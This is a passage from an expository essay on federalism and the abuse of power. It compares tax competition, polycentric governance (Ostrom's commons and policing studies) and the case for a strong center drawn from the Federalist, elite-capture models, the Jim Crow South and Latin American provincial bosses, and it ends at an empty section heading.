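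This is better evidence for the Leviathan hypothesis than a simple correlation, though it depends on the assumption that direct democracy produces more benevolent taxation. Even the less democratic Swiss municipalities face referendums, so the test doesn't show whether exit would restrain a ruler who faces no voters.

### When jurisdictions start unequal

The two territories in the numerical example were identical. *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?* (Cai and Treisman, 2005) shows that competition can have the opposite effect when some jurisdictions start with large advantages, such as natural resources, an educated population or a good location.

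In their model, a territory's output is A·kᵅ·Iᵝ, where A measures its starting advantages, k is the capital that investors place there and I is the government's spending on infrastructure. "Infrastructure" covers anything costly that makes capital more productive, including honest courts. Each government divides its budget between infrastructure and other spending, and investors then choose where to put their money. This creates two effects:

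- The competition effect raises spending on infrastructure everywhere, because a better business environment now attracts capital from outside.
- The polarization effect lowers it in poorly endowed places. Capital leaves them for better places, and infrastructure is worth less when there is less capital to use it.

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate for any country, that α and β are both 0.3, half the territories are well endowed, and all start with the same capital. If the two types are in fact equal, opening the borders to capital raises every government's infrastructure spending by about 66 percent. If one type has a threefold advantage, it more than doubles its spending, while the weaker type spends about a third less than it did when capital couldn't leave. Opening the borders starts to reduce the weaker type's spending when the advantage reaches about two to one.

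Cai and Treisman found a similar pattern in Russia, where private capital could move fairly freely among 89 regions after 1991. Regions with better starting endowments later devoted more of their budgets to market institutions, transport and communications (a correlation of 0.48). They also scored higher on a business magazine's rating of market institutions (0.41). Moscow, St. Petersburg and Samara competed hard for investment. Remote regions such as Tyva and Kalmykia let their roads and pipes decay and spent almost nothing on market development, while local savings went elsewhere.

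Cai and Treisman call this evidence suggestive. It can't show that Tyva would have governed better if its savings had been trapped there. In the model, "other spending" includes both money that officials keep and money they spend on services such as parks, so a government that gives up on attracting investors may become more corrupt or more attentive to its own citizens. But the result undermines the general claim that mobile capital disciplines governments, and suggests that the discipline is weakest in the places with the least to offer investors.

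### Races to the bottom and bailouts

Competition can also push taxes too low to pay for services that residents want. Suppose the two territories from the earlier example have honest governments, and schools, courts and roads cost each of them 20. Both could pay for these services if both charged about 28 percent. But either could cut its rate to about 18 percent and still raise 20, because taxpayers would move in from the other territory, whose revenue would fall to about 12. When the undercutting ends at 20 percent, each government collects 16, which is 4 less than it needs.

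Economists call this a race to the bottom, and it can affect pollution rules and aid to the poor as well as taxes. A state that offers generous aid may attract poor people from elsewhere and drive away the rich people who pay for it. Agrawal and colleagues report that most studies of American welfare before the reforms of the 1990s found that some poor people moved for higher benefits. Other studies found that governments watch their neighbors' benefits and tax rates when they set their own. In a comparison of six American policy areas, Agrawal and two coauthors found that the case for a federal penalty was strongest for the subsidies and tax credits that states use to bid for firms.

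The usual remedy for harmful competition is for the central government to pay part of the cost of services that states would otherwise neglect, or to transfer money to states with weaker tax bases. Several studies find that equalizing transfers lead to higher local tax rates, which helps if competition had pushed them too low. But if local rulers want to tax as much as they can, the same transfers relieve the pressure that restrained them. *State corroding federalism* (Cai and Treisman 2004) also questions whether a central government can be relied on to correct harmful competition.

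A second danger of transfers is that local officials come to expect a rescue, which economists call a soft budget constraint. If a province borrows more than it can repay and defaults, schools may close and banks may fail, so the national government finds it easier to pay than to refuse. Other provinces see this and borrow more. According to Weingast, provincial spending in Argentina in the 1980s and Brazil in the 1990s forced national bailouts and contributed to hyperinflation. In both countries, local branches of the central bank had let provinces pass their debts to the national government.

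Even without a crisis, officials seem to spend outside money less carefully. Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence that local governments in Brazil did more for residents with increases in their own tax revenue than with increases in grants. In Switzerland, a windfall of equalization money led municipalities to spend more for years, mainly to the benefit of public employees.

So the choice of remedy depends partly on what people believe about local officials. Grants help honest governments that are losing a race to the bottom, but they also let dishonest ones avoid the consequences of waste. A central government that can't tell the two apart will either subsidize waste or deny honest governments the help they need.

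### Who cannot leave

People's ability to leave a jurisdiction can protect even those who stay, just as shoppers who compare prices hold them down for those who don't. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a small group of informed movers may be enough to keep local governments competitive.

This works only if the government has to offer everyone the same terms. If a ruler can tell who is able to leave, he can tax them at a lower rate than everyone else. In the numerical example, he would charge 20 percent to those who could leave and 50 percent to those who couldn't. Real governments do something similar when they give a tax holiday to a factory that threatens to move but charge local shops the full rate.

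People can leave a jurisdiction more easily if they have money, portable skills and somewhere willing to take them. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that in wealthy countries federalism may favor the rich because the rich are more mobile. In poor countries, moving to escape bad policy tends to cost more, and local elites may dominate politics. Landowners can't take their land with them when they leave, and if buyers expect bad government to continue, the owners will have to sell for less.

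Exit also gives little protection against rulers who value power more than revenue, since they may be glad to see their critics leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman warned that exit can weaken protest, because the people most likely to complain may be the first to go. In 1980, Fidel Castro opened the port of Mariel to Cubans who wanted to emigrate. About 125,000 left for the United States within months, and Castro stayed in power for another quarter of a century.

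## The view that many overlapping centers govern better than one

Supporters of polycentric governance argue that many overlapping centers of public authority often serve people better than a single hierarchy and are harder for anyone to take over. When several public bodies have authority over the same place, people who can't afford to leave a badly governed city may still be able to turn to another body.

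### The case against one metropolitan government

In the 1950s, a resident of a large American urban area typically lived under a city, a county, a state, the federal government and several special districts. Many reformers saw this as a serious problem. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) summarizes their view as "too many governments and not enough government". The reformers proposed merging local bodies into one government for the whole region, which a political scientist had nicknamed "Gargantua".

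Ostrom and colleagues replied that different services suit territories of different sizes, not that small governments are better. A playground serves a few streets, while dirty air spreads over a whole region, so no single boundary fits both. Overlap is not always wasteful, either. For example, the FBI and a city police force cover the same streets but do mostly different work.

Their definition of a polycentric system has three parts:

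- Many centers make decisions.
- The centers are formally independent, so none can simply give orders to another.
- They take one another into account by competing, by cooperating and making contracts, or by bringing their disputes to a central body such as a court.

Towns that meet only the first two conditions are merely fragmented. McGinnis adds overlap to the core of the definition. Two centers overlap if they share some people, resources or rules. Five governments that each rule a separate island and have nothing to do with one another would be decentralized but not polycentric.

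Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the rules under which the centers adjust to one another. He took the idea of such rules from Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who had introduced the term "polycentricity" in 1951. Ostrom defined a monocentric system as one in which a single office or body has the final monopoly on the legitimate use of force. A polycentric system has no such monopoly, so the law can bind rulers as well as the people they rule. He thought that the federalism and separation of powers in *The Federalist* were polycentric, although Hamilton and Madison never used the word.

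### Arranging a service and producing it

The theory distinguishes between providing a service and producing it. Providing a service means deciding what people should get, raising the money and arranging who may use it, while producing it means doing the work. A town can therefore provide police protection without employing any police officers. Lakewood, a suburb of Los Angeles, did this after becoming a city in 1954 by buying its policing from the county sheriff.

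The distinction between choosing a public service and producing it weakens the argument for merging governments to save money. If a crime laboratory is cheaper to run on a large scale, small towns can share one and still decide separately how they want their streets patrolled. The distinction also gives residents a remedy that doesn't require moving, since a town unhappy with the sheriff can hire another producer or start its own force.

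Vincent Ostrom rejected critics' description of polycentric governance as a market model. Nobody can sell clean air to one household at a time, so a community must organize itself and make its members pay before it can look for a producer. He conceded that officials who cooperate across jurisdictions may collude to raid the public treasury, and that rivalry between public bodies can do harm.

### Groundwater near Los Angeles

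Elinor Ostrom's doctoral dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965), used documents to reconstruct how water users near Los Angeles had tried to save the West Basin, a shared underground reservoir. Cities, water companies and oil companies were pumping out water faster than it was replaced, and seawater was seeping in. If one city pumped less, it alone would have to make do with less, while its neighbors took the water it had left. Erik Nordman quotes her describing the prevailing rule as "take what you can get and keep what you can".

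The pumpers could learn from the nearby Raymond Basin, where the city of Pasadena had sued the other users in 1937. The court asked state engineers to study the basin, and they found that users were taking more water than the basin could sustain. None of the 32 parties could be sure what a judge would decide. All but two agreed to reduce their pumping proportionally, and the judge imposed the agreement on the two holdouts.

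The West Basin was larger, with several hundred pumpers, and no single body took charge of it. Several bodies each took on part of the work:

1. In 1946, the pumpers formed a private association in which they could share information and negotiate.
2. A court ordered an engineering study and in 1961 made the pumpers' agreement to limit their use binding.
3. A new municipal water district brought in water from outside the region.
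4. A replenishment district, which voters approved in 1959, charged pumpers a fee and used the money to refill the basin.
5. The county flood control district injected fresh water along the coast to hold back the sea.

The 1961 judgment allowed users to pump about 64,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). This was roughly twice what the basin gained naturally, and the replenishment district had to make up most of the difference. Users in neighboring Orange County avoided disaster without ever having a court assign pumping rights. Their water district instead charged for pumping and bought water to refill the basin. The successes are therefore better evidence for letting local users choose their institutions than for any particular set of institutions.

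These cases show that self-interested users can agree on limits and enforce them without a single manager. But the users were mostly organizations with money and lawyers, and they relied on state courts and state laws. They also imported water from the Colorado River and elsewhere, which shifted part of the burden of their restraint to other places.

### What long-lived commons have in common

Groundwater is a common-pool resource: it is hard to keep people out, and what one person takes, nobody else can use. Fisheries, forests and irrigation systems are other examples. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared cases in which users had managed such resources for a long time with cases in which they had failed. She found eight features that the durable arrangements tended to share, which she called design principles:

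1. The resource has clear boundaries, and everyone knows who may use it.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and people's duties match their benefits.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious violations.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
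7. Higher governments respect the users' right to organize.
8. In larger systems, local groups work within larger ones, each responsible for tasks of its own size.

The fourth and fifth principles let users restrain one another without a distant police force. Most people will keep a rule if they believe others are keeping it too. Monitoring supports that belief, and a small first penalty warns an offender without driving him out of the group.

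Experiments support part of this reasoning. *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, describes laboratory experiments in which anonymous people who couldn't communicate took too much from a shared resource. They took less once they could talk, even though nothing bound them to keep their promises. In a 2010 review of 91 field studies, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás found good support for the principles but suggested making several of them more precise. A list of features shared by long-lasting institutions can't establish which ones made them last. Elinor Ostrom also warned against turning such findings into one policy for every place.

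### Large and small police departments

By the 1970s, national commissions were making the same complaint about American policing that reformers had made about metropolitan government. They proposed cutting the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 percent and setting a minimum size of 10 to 50 officers. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) noted that none of the major proposals cited evidence.

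Researchers at Indiana University compared similar neighborhoods served by police departments of different sizes. In Indianapolis, they surveyed residents of small suburbs with their own police and residents of adjoining city neighborhoods. They and others did similar work in Chicago, St. Louis, Grand Rapids and Nashville. Elinor Ostrom reports that they found no case in which a large centralized department did better across several measures than smaller departments in similar neighborhoods.

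A larger project then mapped which agencies did what police work in 80 metropolitan areas, chosen from 200 that each had fewer than 1.5 million residents and lay within a single state. The researchers used interviews and documents to gather data on 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes.

Small departments did better at putting officers on the street. Departments with ten or fewer officers assigned nearly all of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56 percent on average. The same team's *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977) reports that at 10 p.m. the median department with 5 to 10 officers had one patrol officer on the street for fewer than 2,400 residents, compared with one for more than 4,200 in the median department with more than 150 officers.

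Other tasks gained from scale. Only 8 percent of the agencies ran their own crime laboratory, 11 percent held adults awaiting trial and 15 percent trained their own recruits. The rest relied on other agencies, so 83 laboratories were enough for all 80 areas. Elinor Ostrom cites a later analysis in which the most efficient departments got more from their resources in areas where many agencies provided direct services such as patrol. Efficiency was also higher where only a few agencies ran laboratories and radio communications.

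The researchers also found much less duplication than the reformers had assumed. Some small towns patrolled their own streets from 8 a.m. to midnight, and the county sheriff took over for the night. State police often patrolled the freeways and left other roads to local forces. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries.

More officers on patrol do not necessarily mean less crime, and the researchers said that this effect had not yet been shown. Large departments also tend to serve central cities, where serious crime may require more detectives, so comparing similar neighborhoods is more convincing than comparing departments by size alone. The sample of 80 areas left out the largest cities and every area that crossed a state line, where coordination was probably hardest. Because the project counted officers and services rather than bribes or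 beatings, it is better evidence about efficiency than about abuse.

*Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that American police widely adopted community policing, but that research has generally found it ineffective. The Indiana findings had seemed to support this approach, which is built on close ties with residents. The article attributes the poor results to strategic behavior among federal, state and local agencies. If that is right, a formally independent local department can still do what a higher government rewards instead of what its residents want.

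### How overlap could restrain officials

Overlapping centers might limit abuse in four ways. The simplest is by giving people alternatives. A town that can replace the sheriff has some power over him, and a citizen who can get the same license from either of two offices has some power over both. This works only when people need just one provider, since a builder who needs permission from five bodies is exposed to abuse by all five.

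Centers can also monitor one another, but extra monitors help only if each has its own reason to look. Suppose one inspector has a 0.5 probability of detecting a bribe. If three inspectors work independently and equally hard, the probability that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. But each may relax because two others are watching. If that lowers each inspector's probability to 0.2, the combined probability falls to 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, which is slightly worse than one diligent inspector.

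People can also appeal from one center to another. Hamilton expected citizens to use the states against the nation and the nation against the states. Vincent Ostrom extended this idea to every government with authority over a person, including cities, counties and special districts. He also extended it to legal and administrative remedies as well as political ones. Someone mistreated by city officials can sue in a state or federal court without waiting for a governor to intervene.

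Overlapping authority can limit the damage when someone captures a government. In the late nineteenth century, political bosses controlled several American cities and some states by choosing candidates who then followed their orders. Vincent Ostrom observed that no boss ever controlled every center of decision in the country. Even the most successful bosses faced legislatures, courts and voters they didn't control, and reformers could use these against them. Ostrom accepted that the bosses' political machines had caused substantial corruption, so his evidence supports only the limited claim that overlapping authority made total capture difficult but didn't prevent local capture.

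### What the Ostroms thought it required

Vincent Ostrom believed that having many governments protects people only if they are also free to form new public bodies when the existing ones don't meet their needs. He imagined general laws under which residents could incorporate a town or district, merge it with another, separate from it or dissolve it. Such laws must let the new body tax everyone who benefits, since otherwise some would leave their neighbors to pay. The West Basin pumpers depended on this freedom when they created their water districts.

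The centers also need courts that can settle their disputes. Judges must be independent, because if a superior can dictate their rulings, nobody's rights are secure. They must also explain their rulings publicly and face criticism from other judges and lawyers.

The most demanding requirement is a constitution that people can enforce against the officials who govern them. For this, Vincent Ostrom wanted ordinary legislatures to have no power to change the constitution, and each branch to be able to block the others. He also thought individuals needed rights they could assert in court, and that some had to be willing to break a law they thought unconstitutional and accept punishment if the courts disagreed. He did not think the constitution could be enforced by one specialized body, because someone would then have to restrain that body.

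Politicians must also be able to compete for office under fair election laws. A party or machine that controls every center can give orders through all of them, even if they are formally independent. Overlapping centers therefore protect people best where courts and elections already work, and even a hundred water districts would do little to restrain a party that has captured both. In a video on the Ostrom Workshop's *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship* page, McGinnis argues that scholars in his own tradition have relied too much on order emerging automatically, and should study how participants' actions strengthen or weaken the system.

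### Unequal centers

Critics object that formal independence can hide large differences in power. A company with a legal department can attend every hearing, choose the forum most likely to favor it and press for a new one if it loses, while a poor village may not be able to send anyone. In a 2019 article on the "black box of power" in polycentric governance, Tiffany Morrison and colleagues distinguished three kinds of power: the formal authority to make rules, the discretion of those who carry them out, and the ability to define what the problem is. Counting the independent centers reveals little about the last two.

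City boundaries can also protect privilege. If a rich suburb becomes a separate city, its residents can keep their taxes for their own schools and parks. Vincent Ostrom replied that one large government doesn't treat neighborhoods equally either, because wealthy and educated residents are better at getting what they want from central officials. He also suspected that housing markets might explain segregation better than city limits do. His reply weakens the case for merging governments, but much of it rests on what he called casual observation. It also doesn't fully answer the objection, because poor residents of a merged city at least have a claim on the same tax base as rich ones.

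*The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges* (Thiel, 2017) reviewed 36 papers on environmental governance and found that researchers had given too little attention to constitutional rules and how those rules relate to distribution. These topics matter most for abuse of power because they concern who can change the rules and who gains from them.

### A mixed record

Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, gathered 179 empirical articles published between 2006 and 2020 and examined 112 of them closely. About half of the 112 assessed how well polycentric arrangements performed. Many case studies found that such arrangements helped people use natural resources sustainably or adapt to change, often only if the centers had effective ways to coordinate. Nearly a dozen studies found that these arrangements gave people room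 to experiment and learn.

Other studies found that polycentric arrangements were ineffective or harmed outsiders. At least a dozen linked them to higher costs of reaching and carrying out agreements. Many from poorer countries raised the concern that reforms in the name of polycentric governance had undermined the authority of local resource users, the people the theory was supposed to empower.

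The evidence is insufficient for a confident estimate of how often such systems succeed. Baldwin and colleagues abandoned a planned systematic comparison of cases because the studies defined their concepts too differently. Single case studies were the most common design, and most studies covered two years or less, a period in which decline is easy to miss. Morrison (2017) followed the governance of Australia's Great Barrier Reef over several decades and found that the network of bodies protecting the reef stayed dense and stable in form even as political and economic pressures changed how well it worked.

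Overlap can also make it hard for voters to know whom to blame. If a river is polluted and a city, a state agency and a water district all had some duty to prevent it, each can blame the others. Baldwin and colleagues cite Evan Lieberman's 2011 study of infectious disease in South Africa for an example of a failed polycentric response. Supporters can answer that responsibility is often just as obscure inside a large bureaucracy because subordinates tell superiors what they want to hear, an argument Vincent Ostrom made about all large hierarchies. But voters can at least dismiss the head of a hierarchy, so the supporters' answer is stronger if a polycentric system assigns each task clearly and gives a court or another body the power to decide who failed.

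### From a water basin to the world

The successful commons were mostly local, and their users could often meet, watch one another and appeal to a higher authority. Supporters usually answer doubts about whether this can work on a larger scale by citing the eighth design principle, under which small groups work within larger ones. That principle explains how hundreds of pumpers could manage a basin, but at the global level there is no government above the largest group to make its agreements binding.

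In a 1999 article in *Science*, Elinor Ostrom and four coauthors listed reasons why local lessons might not carry over to global resources. More participants and greater cultural differences make agreement harder. Nations generally have to consent to a treaty before it binds them, so a holdout can refuse terms like those the judge imposed on the last two parties in the Raymond Basin. Change may also come too fast for people to learn by trial and error. And people in one groundwater basin can learn from a failed experiment in another, but there is only one planet on which to experiment.

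## The view that a strong center protects people from local rulers

Supporters of a strong center argue that the government closest to people is often the one most likely to abuse them, and that only a higher government can stop it. A Black sharecropper in Mississippi in 1900, for example, could not vote in practice and could seldom afford to leave. The sheriff, judge and legislature all answered to the same white voters, so he needed help from someone with the authority to overrule the state.

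Thomas Hobbes argued for undivided authority in *Leviathan* (1651). He reasoned that people accept a ruler to escape a condition in which everyone must defend himself against everyone else, and that they escape it only if some person or assembly can settle every dispute. If one body commands the army and another controls the taxes that pay for it, nobody can judge a quarrel between them. Either they fight, or one gives way and the other is the real sovereign. Hobbes wrote that "powers divided mutually destroy each other", and he blamed the English Civil War on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared power.

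Switzerland and Canada have each lasted more than 150 years as federations, so Hobbes overstated the danger of dividing sovereignty. He also left subjects with almost no protection against the sovereign himself. But his starting point holds even without an undivided sovereign. People need protection from their neighbors as well as from their rulers, and a government too weak to restrain those neighbors does not make people free.

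### Laws that only an army could enforce

Hamilton and Madison defended the states as a check on the nation, but also made much of the case for a strong center. Under the confederation that the Constitution replaced, Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but could not tax or command individual citizens. The states paid only a fraction of the money Congress asked for.

In *Federalist* No. 15, Hamilton argued that this failure came from a mistake in design, because Congress gave its orders to states instead of individuals. He reasoned that a law without a penalty is only advice, and that courts can punish a person but punishing a government takes an army. A Congress that gives orders to states must therefore put up with disobedience or start a war. The states know this, and each has less reason to pay once it sees its neighbors holding back.

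*Federalist* No. 16 proposes that national laws apply to individuals, through ordinary courts and officers. Hamilton argued that when a national measure needs the help of state legislatures, they can defeat it by choosing "not to act, or to act evasively". If federal officers could carry it out themselves, he expected that a defiant state would have to obstruct them openly, which is riskier and harder to justify to its own citizens.

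### Why a small territory suits a faction

A center that can enforce its laws won't necessarily treat people better than the states do, but in *Federalist* No. 10 Madison gives a reason to expect that it will. He starts with factions, which he defines as groups whose shared passion or interest is opposed to other citizens' rights or to the common good. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction is more dangerous because it can win elections and use the government to oppress people.

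Madison thought majority factions form more easily in small territories. A small society has fewer distinct interests, so one of them is more likely to make up a majority. A majority also takes fewer people, and they live close enough together to discover their strength and act on it. In a large republic, a group that dominates one state has to bargain with groups that don't share its aims.

Suppose a faction makes up 30 percent of the voters in a country of ten equal states. If it has 60 percent of the voters in four states and 10 percent in the other six, it can govern four states while losing every national vote. But the faction could instead be a persecuted group that takes refuge in those four states, so Madison's argument supports a strong center only when the faction is the oppressor.

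### When the rich control a small government

A small group can also control a local government without a majority. In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, Bardhan and Mookherjee model how this happens. Two parties compete for poor, middle-income and rich voters. Informed voters in each class vote partly on what each party's policy would do for them, while campaign spending sways uninformed voters. Richer people are more likely to be informed. A lobby of rich citizens funds the campaigns and gives more to a party whose policy suits it.

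Each party then chooses a policy as if it were adding up people's welfare with unequal weights. A poor person's weight is the share of poor people who are informed. A rich person's weight is

αᵣ + ℓ·χ·G

where αᵣ is the share of rich people who are informed, ℓ is the share who contribute to the lobby, χ is the power of campaign money and G is the party's chance of winning. Campaign money is more powerful where more voters are uninformed. If everyone were informed, it would have no effect and every person would count equally.

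As an example, a district might be 60 percent poor, 30 percent middle-income and 10 percent rich, with 30, 60 and 90 percent of these classes informed. Then 55 percent of voters are uninformed, so this example uses 0.55 for χ. If half the rich contribute and the race is even, a poor person has a weight of 0.3 in the parties' plans and a rich person about 1.04. If all the rich contribute and one party is certain to win, a rich person has a weight of 1.45 in that party's plans, nearly five times that of a poor person.

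Local governments are more vulnerable when voters know less about them because reporters neglect them, or when a few rich families can organize more easily in one district than the rich can across a country. They are also more vulnerable where one party dominates locally but faces serious competition nationally.

Other features of the model make national capture worse. Local elections may be less predictable than national ones, which gives the lobby less reason to back a favorite. National parties can also move campaign money to the districts with the most uninformed voters, so a contribution buys more influence. Power-sharing between parties, as in a coalition government, however, limits national capture. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2002), in *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments*, conclude that decentralization will tend to increase capture in very unequal districts and reduce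 it in more equal ones.

Field studies partly support this view. *Political Decentralization* (Mookherjee 2015) reviews research showing that elite capture tends to be greater in places that are poor, remote, unequal or less literate. In Bangladesh, villages with more unequal landholding were worse at directing a food-for-education program to the poor. In parts of the Indian state of Maharashtra where one landowning caste held more of the land, wages were lower and fewer poor people used programs meant for them. Yet measures of social capital, including trust in local leaders, were higher where elites had more control, so a satisfaction survey could miss capture entirely.

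Some evidence weakens the case for a strong center. Experiments in Indonesia varied how much control local elites had over who received cash transfers and found little or no capture. In West Bengal, Bardhan and Mookherjee found that village governments distributed services within their villages about as well in poor and unequal places as elsewhere. The larger bias came from higher levels of government, which allocated less money to places with more poverty and more unequal landholding.

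### The Jim Crow South

The American South from the 1890s to the 1960s offers the strongest evidence for this view, because its rulers used lawful state powers to build undemocratic governments inside a country that held competitive national elections. Political scientists call this subnational authoritarianism.

The Fifteenth Amendment prohibits states from denying the vote because of race, so southern politicians wrote rules that didn't mention race. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to pay a poll tax and to read a section of the constitution or explain it to a registrar's satisfaction. The registrars were white and could pass or fail whomever they liked. Other southern states adopted similar rules. The Democratic Party, which won almost every general election, also kept Black voters out of its primaries, and employers, sheriffs and mobs punished people who tried to register.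 In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

Each branch of the national government let this happen. In 1890, the House passed a bill to have federal officials supervise congressional elections, but the Senate never passed it. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black voters, partly because it doubted that a court could enforce such an order against the mass of the white population. It told the plaintiffs to seek relief from the state's people or from the political branches.

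Presidents had their own reasons not to intervene. Southern Democrats rarely lost elections, so they built up the seniority that made them committee chairmen. Their states' House seats were also based on populations that included Black residents who couldn't vote. Gibson (2005), in *Boundary Control*, quotes what Franklin Roosevelt told Black leaders who wanted his support for a federal antilynching bill. If he backed it, he said, southern legislators "will block every bill I ask Congress to pass."

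In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued from this history that the main beneficiaries of American federalism had been southern whites, who gained the freedom to oppress Black people. He wrote that "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism".

### What changed between 1957 and 1965

In September 1957, Arkansas's governor used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower put the Guard under federal control and sent Army paratroopers to escort the students. Federal control of the Guard, which Illinois fought in court in 2025, protected Black citizens from a governor in this case.

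Eisenhower also signed a civil rights act that month. It let the attorney general sue officials who interfered with voting rights, but each lawsuit was slow, and registrars could do as little as they dared to comply with an order. Dallas County, Alabama, which includes Selma, had about 15,000 Black residents of voting age. The Supreme Court later noted that after four years of litigation there, Black registration had risen from 156 to 383.

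The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited segregation in public accommodations and discrimination in employment. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied Hamilton's recommendation in *Federalist* No. 16 to elections. It suspended literacy tests in the places with the worst records and authorized federal examiners to register voters there, so local registrars could no longer defeat the law by doing nothing. Those places also needed federal approval to change their voting rules, which stopped officials from replacing each forbidden device with a new one. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7 percent before the act to about 60 percent in 1967.

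Federal power did not do this alone. Black southerners had organized for years, and the violence against marchers in Selma helped persuade Congress to act. Gibson argues that national intervention is unlikely to succeed unless capable local allies are ready to use it.

### How local rulers keep the center out

Roosevelt's excuse fits a wider pattern. Gibson asks how undemocratic governors survive in democratic countries, and starts from the observation that the stronger side in a fight wants to keep it private, while the weaker side wants outsiders to join in. A provincial boss therefore tries to keep conflicts inside his province. His opponents try to interest national parties, judges and reporters. Gibson calls the boss's side of this struggle boundary control and divides it into three strategies:

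- The parochialization of power means dominating the province's legislature, courts, towns and elections.
- The nationalization of influence means becoming useful to national leaders, usually by delivering votes and legislators.
- The monopolization of linkages means controlling the channels between the province and the capital, such as federal money, party nominations and news.

Carlos Juárez used all three in Santiago del Estero, a poor province in northern Argentina. He first became governor in 1949 and regained the office in 1983, the year democracy returned to the country. His electoral laws favored the largest party and rural areas, so in 2002 his Peronist party won 71 percent of the seats in the provincial legislature with 38 percent of the vote. The provincial police intelligence service kept more than 40,000 secret files in a province of 800,000 people. While Juárez's wife was governor,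 the largest local newspaper reprinted national articles critical of her. Her followers filed hundreds of lawsuits, and the newspaper stopped reprinting the articles.

Nearly 90 percent of the provincial budget came from the national government. The governor controlled how this money was distributed, so even the opposition mayors of the provincial capital had to cooperate. Presidents received votes in Congress in return.

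Juárez lost control when a local crime became national news. In February 2003, a woman collecting cattle bones found the bodies of two young women, and investigators linked the murders to members of the provincial elite. Protests drew reporters from Buenos Aires. In April 2004, President Néstor Kirchner used the constitutional power of federal intervention to remove the governor, had the couple arrested and appointed his own delegate to run the province.

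Events in the Mexican state of Oaxaca are less favorable to the case for a strong center. Vicente Fox's election as president in 2000 ended the long national rule of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) but strengthened José Murat, the state's PRI governor. Fox needed PRI governors' cooperation and had little reason to challenge them. Murat replaced the federal officials who monitored spending in his state, and in five years he suspended or removed the authorities of 140 of its 570 municipalities.

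In 2004, the national leaders of two opposition parties forced their reluctant local branches into an alliance against Murat's chosen successor, who won by 47.5 percent to 44.3 percent amid charges of fraud. An opposition alliance won the governorship in 2010. Gibson's later book, also called *Boundary Control*, credits local activists, civic groups and national parties. Officials from Mexico City mostly stayed out, and when they did intervene, they usually helped the incumbents.

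In both places, the national government funded most of the budget of a local government that abused its citizens. A national government can therefore have more than enough power to restrain a local ruler and still prefer to work with him.

### Measuring democracy in the American states

*Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grumbach 2022) tries to measure how much American states still differ in how democratic they are. Its State Democracy Index covers 2000 to 2018 and combines 51 indicators, including waiting times at polling places, registration rules, the voting rights of people convicted of felonies, partisan bias in district maps and how closely policy follows public opinion.

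A statistical model treats each state's democratic performance in each year as a hidden score and estimates the score that best predicts all the indicators together. The data determine the weight of most indicators. Grumbach then compared the change in a state's score when one party gained control of its government with the change in states where control stayed the same. Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between states such as Alabama and Vermont.

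Republican control of the whole state government lowered the score by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations, a large effect. Closer competition between the parties was associated with a modest improvement. Polarization had almost no effect, and changes in a state's racial makeup explained little. Much of the decline came from new district maps and election laws after Republican victories in 2010. North Carolina went from one of the highest scores to one of the lowest. In its 2018 congressional elections, Republicans won about 50.3 percent of the two-party vote and 10 of 13 seats.

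The main dispute is over what should count as a loss of democracy. Many of the indicators are rules, which may change without keeping many people from voting. Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons, for example, found in 2021 that strict voter identification laws had no significant negative effect on registration or turnout. Some scholars also doubt that refusing to make voting easier amounts to backsliding. And if a measure gives higher scores to policies that one party favors, it may partly reflect which party governs.

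Grumbach replies that his definition is narrow and that insisting on a definition both parties accept would create its own bias. He counts district maps that favor either party as a loss of democracy. His result also holds when all indicators are weighted equally and when he assigns 100,000 sets of random weights. These checks are a better defense of the weights than of the choice of indicators. The evidence from North Carolina's maps doesn't depend on the index, since anyone can compare the votes with the seats.

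Grumbach has since extended the data to 2023 in *State Democracy Index 2.0*. He writes that recent differences between states are much smaller than those that existed before the civil rights era.

### The United States beside Latin America

In some ways, an undemocratic state government in the United States now has more freedom than its counterparts in Argentina, Brazil or Mexico. The federal government can sue a state, pass laws that bind it and, in some circumstances, send troops, but it cannot suspend a governor as Kirchner did in Argentina. American states also draw the districts for the national House and set many of the rules for federal elections, while national authorities run those elections in the three Latin American federations. A state government that shuts out voters can therefore affect who governs the country.

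Cities are also a weaker counterweight to state governments in the United States than in Latin America. Between 1997 and 2010, opposition parties in Mexico won 18 governorships from the PRI in contests the parties led themselves, and in 15 of those cases they had already governed a major city. American state legislatures can often override cities, as Texas did with a broad law in 2023. This comparison supports the polycentric view as much as the case for a strong center, because provincial rulers in Latin America faced pressure from both the national government and cities.

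American governors have a harder time isolating their states, however, because federal agencies operate everywhere, the national market is closely integrated, and the same two parties compete across the country. Argentine and Mexican presidents have left undemocratic governors in place when they needed those governors' support, and removing one doesn't guarantee that the next will govern democratically.

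### When the center sides with the oppressor

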